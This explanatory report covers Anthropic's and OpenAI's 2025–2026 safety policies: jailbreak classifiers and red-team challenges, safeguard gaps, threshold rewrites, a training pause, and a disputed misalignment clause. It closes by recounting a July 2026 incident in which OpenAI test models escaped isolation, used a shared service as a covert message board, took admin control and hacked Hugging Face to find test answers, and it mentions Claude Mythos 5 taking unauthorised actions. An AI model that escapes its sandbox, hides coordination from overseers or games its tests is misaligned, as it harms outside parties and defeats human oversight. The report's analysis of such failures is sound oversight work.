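Karnofsky gives even more credit to the policy's effect on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure that outside platforms offering Claude ran the same protections.

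Karnofsky describes people with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous, but he doesn't say how many departments took part. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) names five of the groups that contributed to work on the policy, including the Frontier Red Team, Trust & Safety, and Security and Compliance.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, had become Responsible Scaling Officer that October. The officer took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the protections, and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what the standard required. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. People whose work endangered the goal met resistance and might have to answer to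 senior managers. Without the policy, he thinks, some teams would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't, and the protections would have been weak because they depended on every team.

### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers made misuse much harder. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). They needed about 50 hours on average.

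However, the challenge, which produced the most impressive result, tested an earlier system. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller, and it wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. At first they covered only biological weapons, which the challenge had not tested, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

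Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to release. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. This is good evidence about known techniques but weaker evidence about those a determined attacker might invent. The company therefore offered rewards of up to $26,000 for new universal jailbreaks. These and other tests found a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic said it had found a remedy for each.

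### The safeguards report and what it missed

Anthropic wanted a document explaining to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on this safeguards report, found the work useful in itself. The writers had to gather information from many parts of the company, and with it in one place, they could see where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

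The public version discloses some of the weak points. Anthropic said its protections were weaker against attackers who needed only a little help from the model, or who chose a kind of weapon the company hadn't focused on. It expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak might be available on up to one day in five.

It also acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret the standard in different ways. A strict reading might require protection against every path to harm, but Anthropic chose to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths. This is sensible, since no filter stops everything, but the company was interpreting a standard it had to meet.

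The report still influenced staff after they finished it. Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about exempting customers or changing the classifiers, and colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain a change in the next update. That discouraged staff from weakening the protections but didn't stop them when they had a good reason.

But for almost a year, Anthropic overlooked a large gap in the protections. Like other AI companies, it pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms these contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and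 the logging, so reviewers didn't see what the classifiers flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not reliably have screened out the kind of attacker the classifiers were meant to stop.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world, but it now considered other undiscovered gaps more likely. It corrected its February 2026 assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

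In the safeguards report, Anthropic had promised to list its deployed models across different products and check that it could still run the classifiers on them. This process evidently missed the gap. Anthropic's classifiers existed, unlike the Nimrod's fire suppression system, but the company relied on them without finding out everywhere they were missing. An engineer who ran the contractors' platforms could probably have told Anthropic about the gap if asked.

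Anthropic itself disclosed the problem in its August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report but was surprised that the company revealed so many. That supports publishing regular assessments, although outsiders can't tell what a company leaves out.

### Security and the change about insiders

Karnofsky considers the policy's effect on information security mixed. It started a company-wide effort, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. One required employees to give a reason and get a second person's approval before accessing model weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, the limit would make them slow to steal and give security staff a better chance of noticing. The limits were still preliminary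 in May 2025, but Anthropic said installing them had forced staff to learn how data left its systems, which also helped them detect other problems.

Karnofsky thinks it was good that the company expanded its security work, and he considers the data limits a fairly good bet. He is less sure that protecting the weights deserved so much attention, and worries that it took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

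Under the policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. It reported 5.2 per cent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. This barely met the requirement, and a slightly stricter definition of "adjacent" might have put the figure below 5 per cent.

Staff also disagreed about whom the security standard was meant to defend against, and a public goal can't coordinate people very well when they disagree about that. Some believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thinks the company probably met this easier version even without measures such as the data limits.

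On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic adopted the easier version in writing. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the ASL-3 Security Standard covers. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It counted employees as sophisticated insiders if they had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, so the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

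Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this happen. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is plausible, although a single thief could give many people access by publishing a stolen copy. The safeguards report considered that possibility and judged it unlikely.

The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning. When a company changes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders have good reason to wonder whether it would have met the old one. Anthropic recorded the change publicly, calling it a "minor revision", and its rule requiring a second person's approval still offered some protection against insiders. But nobody outside the company could have held it to the earlier text, because the United States had no binding regulation of frontier AI, as the post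 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out at the time.

### The lapses of 2024

Anthropic had also changed its policy after failing to follow it in 2024. That October it published its first review of its own compliance, which found four lapses.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Testers finished one round of evaluations three days late | Lengthened the interval from three months to six |
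| Testers replaced the policy's provisional tests of autonomy without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such gaps |
| Testers had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the required sixfold safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts |

Anthropic judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track whether it was complying. It amended the policy in response to three of the cases.

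Some of these amendments are what Adler and Borys called repair. Anthropic believed that the new autonomy tests measured the relevant ability better than the provisional ones, and it would make little sense to keep a worse test just because it was named in the policy. The safety margin was also hard to enforce, because testers didn't yet know how to predict it with confidence.

The missing techniques are more worrying. Anthropic argued that the risk was minimal partly because its evaluations still showed models well below the thresholds, but some of those evaluations were the weak ones. The company deserves credit for publishing its lapses, which BAE Systems did not do with its unfinished work on the Nimrod. But Anthropic was also judging how serious its own mistakes were.

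### How much credit the policy deserves

The claim that the policy caused all this work depends heavily on Karnofsky's account. He was in a good position to see what happened, but he had also helped to design such policies and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped the implied promise to pause. The rewrite relies on forcing functions, meaning public goals or requirements that make an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. The classifiers are his best example of such work, so he has a reason to credit the policy with them. But he also readily describes the confusion over security and takes some of the blame for emphasising the protection of weights. Anthropic also says that the policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, but that isn't independent confirmation.

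There is also no similar company that lacked the requirement and could serve as a comparison. Anthropic says some other developers have since introduced similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic, followed their own frameworks, or responded to the same danger. In the last case, Anthropic might have built its classifiers even without the requirement.

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required safeguards against biological weapons but listed advanced hacking only as an ability to investigate, without a fixed threshold or required safeguards. The company aimed its new classifiers at biological weapons, which is a little more evidence that the requirement mattered. But Anthropic has also said that it focused on biological weapons because of the potential consequences, and that concern could explain both the requirement and the classifiers.

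There is better evidence that the policy affected when Anthropic built the protections and how its departments worked together. The company had published its plans in advance, and it gave two new models different protections based on their test results. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would eventually have built something similar without the policy. The evidence also does not show whether the classifiers have prevented an attack.

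Karnofsky is unsure that the work was worth all the effort. Moderate protection across many dangerous subjects might have done more good than strong protection in a few, and he doesn't think novices making weapons is the most serious danger from AI. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be such a goal, but one interpretation of the security standard was too easy and the other was probably out of reach.

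## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had prompted its weapons safeguards. The new version, 3.0, no longer implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before the safeguards came into use. He believed the stricter policy was making Anthropic worse at judging risk. Critics thought the company was abandoning a rule shortly before it became expensive to follow.

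### What the higher thresholds would have required

The 2025 safeguards belonged to the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had left the later levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them. These models might, for example, substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, or dramatically accelerate AI research. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that Anthropic would at that point have to protect its model weights from government hackers, and perhaps stop those hackers from jailbreaking its models.

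Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

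The promise to pause had an escape clause. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader. If another company had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own and would then press the US government to regulate. With several competitors close behind, Anthropic could plausibly have used this clause the first time the promise became hard to keep. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

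### How a strict rule can distort judgment

Suppose testers think there is about an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means a few months of work on filters, the company can treat the model as dangerous and lose little by being wrong. But if crossing it means stopping for years while competitors continue, everyone involved has a reason to ask for one more study. The old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and a company can apply that rule honestly as long as the consequences of failing are tolerable.

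Karnofsky reports an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its protections would be ready in time. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one insider's account, given in support of the rewrite, but it is also an awkward admission about his own employer. It is good evidence that Anthropic had a motive to find its models safe, though it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

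He thought the work on protections suffered too. Staff had prepared urgently for the third level because they could see how to reach it. For the fourth, they could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

He developed a theory of forcing functions from this contrast, in which a public goal works well if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that the company can be confident in advance that the effort won't be better spent elsewhere. By analogy, he says he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record. Anthropic set its old goals by asking how much protection would make the risk low. Karnofsky had helped promote that approach, partly because he assumed companies would object to anything they couldn't do.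 He hadn't expected the commitments to become so hard to revise.

If a goal fails these tests, he expects staff to follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and to resent safety work in general. The programmers who avoided writing new subroutines because of the paperwork behaved similarly.

The theory fits goals for engineers better than limits on executives. Staff are more likely to build a filter if they believe they can, but a goal that the company can always achieve will never make it hold back a model. The old policy was supposed to motivate engineers and limit executives. Karnofsky's evidence that it motivated engineers badly at higher levels doesn't show how a company should limit its executives.

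### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
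| Well-resourced groups make new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat | A similar argument that covers stronger attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
| A model with access to sensitive systems sabotages them | Report on what the models can do, how they behave and how the company monitors them | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
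| AI automates the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development and publish the findings | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic says it can't commit by itself to the measures in the right-hand column, because if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection and reserve the right to lower it, but now promises a lower level, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

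Anthropic kept all its existing protections but dropped some future obligations. It no longer has to make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, and GovAI found no explanation for this.

Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, both involving AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic must then match them before going ahead. Both situations seem rare, since a company seldom knows that much about its rivals.

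The main substitute for the old deadlines is a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its first goals included starting unconventional "moonshot" security projects, keeping central records of all critical AI development, and finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic grades its own progress and must explain changed or missed goals in its Risk Reports. It says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

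Some of these goals are much easier to judge than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a policy proposal, another of the early goals, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a security project described as ambitious really was. When Anthropic set the record-keeping goal, it had not yet noticed the gap in the safeguards on its contractors' platforms, so it was evidently far from meeting that goal.

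### Thresholds that keep moving

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". For known weapons, it could keep its safeguards on. At the higher thresholds it had no finished protections, so it had to rely on judgment, as it later did when it concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 couldn't replace rare weapons experts.

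The exact wording of a threshold becomes very important when people use judgment to apply it. Anthropic changed the wording of both higher thresholds within five months of the rewrite, along with much else.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | New wording for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when its commitments don't require it |
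| 3.2 | 29 April | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews, and regular briefings for its trustees |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New wording for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Automated research reworded again; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Reports; public notice of redactions |

Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. From May, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The change therefore required less damage but more ability, since a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its most valuable member. Anthropic used the May wording in its conclusion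 about Fable 5.1, and might have found it harder to give a reassuring answer under the February wording.

The threshold for automated research changed more. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July, the test has been whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause.

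Anthropic's definition of doubled progress sets a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and progress would count as doubled only if that gain came in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity could fall well short of that.

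In July, Anthropic also said it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other sources of progress were declining, so that overall progress stayed level or slowed. It reasons that such a trend could well continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could come to depend on its models for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

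Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to define, and its reasons for the changes are plausible, but it was redefining the thresholds as its models approached them. The board must approve a change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. A waiting period, or a rule that new wording applies only to untested models, would have removed much of the suspicion with little added burden.

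Other revisions affected who can check the company's reasoning. In version 3.0, from February, Anthropic promised the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, from July, it guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic says it made the change because it has grown and some of the material is very sensitive. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft, while version 3.4 only has the company ask for internal feedback. A tester outside the smaller group may now find it harder to see how the company used her results.

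### Objections to the rewrite

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers to release with "reasonable-to-us arguments". The people who judge those arguments also want to release the model, so they may sincerely accept a weak one. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had mostly been deciding this way already, for example with Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the company credit for admitting it, and thought that breaking a commitment openly was better than changing the policy just before a release, as Anthropic had done with its security standard in May 2025.

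The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, sees the rewrite as part of a pattern. In its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies as soon as they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", which fits the prediction well. Gallagher adds that a law requiring companies to follow their own policies gives little protection against a company that rewrites its policy first.

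Hermle and Leicht were broadly right, although Anthropic rewrote its policy before a model had made that necessary. Gallagher and Karnofsky both think the old policy failed because it bound only one company, and Karnofsky accepts that society can't leave the problem to companies. Gallagher concludes that outsiders should write the standards.

GovAI's researchers were initially rather negative but became more positive as they studied the details. Their biggest concern was that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger high but defends the release would get much less attention. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments. But GovAI had never thought a pause likely, so its researchers considered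 the loss smaller than other critics did.

They also worried that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy would copy the retreat without adding the new reports or goals. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. These are good suggestions because they would restrain executives without requiring protections that nobody can build.

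Another complaint, made by GovAI, is that Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem. One forum commenter had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to act.

GovAI preferred the rewrite to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Instead, it dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI's reasoning is persuasive if those were the only options, but Anthropic might also have kept a milder automatic consequence, such as a fixed delay of a few months. That would have created less pressure to skew the findings than an open-ended pause.

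### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rules years ahead, and that a company stuck with a bad rule will spend its effort on the wrong things. He wants the greatest possible reduction in risk per unit of "business pain", because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work. He would like people to judge each change on its merits and stop treating any loosening as suspect.

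He doubts that the threat of a pause ever motivated staff much. In his experience, the public goal mattered more, because failure would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. He thinks more specific and realistic goals could make up for a weaker threat, but he calls this an open question. His account of the 2025 safeguards gives the idea some support, but that work took place while the threat of a pause still existed, so it can't show how well staff respond without that threat.

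Karnofsky says that keeping the promise and adding the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would have given staff two conflicting sets of priorities, and that the report writers would still have needed to prove that every model met its standard. He expects people to be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't stop the company's work. Anthropic's later conduct offers modest support for this. In August it disclosed the gap in its contractors' safeguards and raised an earlier risk rating, but neither admission required it to hold anything back.

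Some critics would have preferred Anthropic to wait until it had no choice but to use the escape clause, so that using it would serve as a warning. Karnofsky expects that the evidence would still have been ambiguous, that hardly anyone would have been alarmed, and that other developers would have learned that a company can drop such commitments whenever they become burdensome. He also thinks that if Anthropic had stopped alone, it would have looked deluded and helped its competitors raise money. He argues that a company that is winning is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down.

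He acknowledged that nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap. A company that cares about safety has to set a high standard, and outsiders then have to compare other companies with it. This depends on enough people reading the documents and on companies caring what those readers think. He also wrote that he didn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own.

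### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down twice in the following nine months. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), the company used the pause to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it trains and tests models.

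More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop a way to slow AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it too. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve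 safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained the pause by saying that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better security and alignment before it trained the next generation of models. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The paragraph doesn't mention a capability threshold or the Responsible Scaling Policy.

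Nothing in version 3.4 of the policy appears to have required the delay either. One of its two promises to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and Amodei wrote in the same paragraph that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, which hardly anyone claims. The closest passage is the April statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which allows a delay but doesn't require one.

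Executive discretion is therefore the best explanation. Amodei calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalize them over time. The policy may have helped indirectly, since the Roadmap had already made security and alignment public goals. The employees' letter and the summer's incidents probably mattered at least as much, even if no new incident prompted the November decision.

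Both sides of the argument can cite the delay. Anthropic slowed down without a rule that forced it to, as defenders of flexibility had hoped. But Karnofsky had argued in February against slowing down alone, and Anthropic did that in November, although its competitors had made no matching promise. His prediction still holds as he worded it, because the policy didn't cause the delay. He had also acknowledged that a pause by one company might make sense in some circumstances.

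Critics can reply that the same few people can end the delay as easily as they began it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee (not the Adler of Adler and Borys), had already responded to the summer pauses by asking for predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", according to Nolan. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, thought a fake pause would be a serious risk for the company because an employee would probably expose it. Both points are reasonable, and an outsider can't tell whether the pause was real without seeing Anthropic's training schedule.

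The delay was also small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it while AI was increasingly improving itself. By the model's estimate, it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that even that wait is hopelessly inadequate.

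Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is far less than the years that Karnofsky feared under the old policy. The delay is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders would choose one that could lose them their position. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Under the present policy, Anthropic's executives will decide what counts as satisfactory when the time comes, while a new model is waiting, whereas an old-style rule would have defined it beforehand.

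## OpenAI's disputed safeguard and the July 2026 security incident

Anthropic's argument in 2026 was over whether to keep a strict rule, while OpenAI and its critics disagreed that February about what an existing one required. The rule was a clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on protecting the company from its own models. In July, some of those models did roughly what the clause was meant to prevent.

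### A clause about use inside the company

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High, the lower of its framework's two levels, in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. For example, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while the previous version completed 8. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

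OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. Most are meant to stop thieves and malicious customers, but one concerns the model itself: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment". A model that is good at hacking might get around the controls OpenAI uses to monitor and contain it.

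The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had apparently deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The complaint mattered legally because California had just begun requiring large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also called the clause's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

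### Testing the two readings

Four parts of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber ability | The clause itself, with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project's |
| The risk listed beside those safeguards | Models that bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
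| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category | Either |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy as one of five arguments that the safeguards are sufficient | Midas Project's |

OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose, since each safeguard is supposed to address the risk listed beside it. But the clause specifies how strong the safeguards must be and what scale of use they apply to, and it could easily have included autonomy as a condition.

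The appendix is more awkward for OpenAI because it allows the company to satisfy the requirement by showing, through evaluations, that a model can't act autonomously. OpenAI would then have to prove the lack of autonomy to comply, but in February it treated that lack as a reason it didn't have to prove anything. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, although OpenAI may be sincere about what it originally meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

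On either reading, OpenAI needed to know how autonomous the model was, but it acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. But the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attack challenges run by Irregular, a security company.

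With such evidence, the outcome depended on the burden of proof, which OpenAI set differently for hacking and autonomy. It assumed the model's hacking ability was dangerous because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no firm evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, since a model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from start to finish, which OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can do this comes very close to meeting the framework's own definition of long-range autonomy, so taking the precaution in both cases would have been more consistent.

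OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model for signs of misalignment and considered the results reassuring. But the monitors checked the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI accepted that they would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to build better safeguards or limit its own use of the model. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, supported the judgment on autonomy. Anthropic also narrowed a requirement in May 2025, shortly before it had to meet it, but it changed the text first, whereas OpenAI explained its narrower reading on the day of the release.

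In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no known public decision on the complaint. In September he opened an investigation into the July incident, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta has some extra leverage because OpenAI made binding security commitments to him when it restructured in 2025.

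The clause may also have become harder to enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The risk procedures in the new document apply only "in some cases" to models used inside the company.

### Two months of warnings

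During an internal hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows how much its staff had already seen.

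| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed a model using a shared software service as a message board for other models, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert found that models in a hacking test were using the message board and probing the network; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline |
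| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed, with the service rebuilt |
| 8 July | Models regained access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

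Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The May warning may have been the most valuable because the research model was still in training. During one of the training runs that produced it, models increasingly shared information with each other without permission, and the rise was sharp. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also highlights OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May to investigate, the model might not have learned some of the behaviors it used in July.

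By 5 July, people in at least two parts of the company had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response that day didn't know about it or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a software flaw. Their staff closed the hole they had found, removed a shared password and reported the flaw to the supplier. These sensible steps repaired the service, but they restarted the tests without finding out why the models kept attacking it. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear how widely the May observation was shared.

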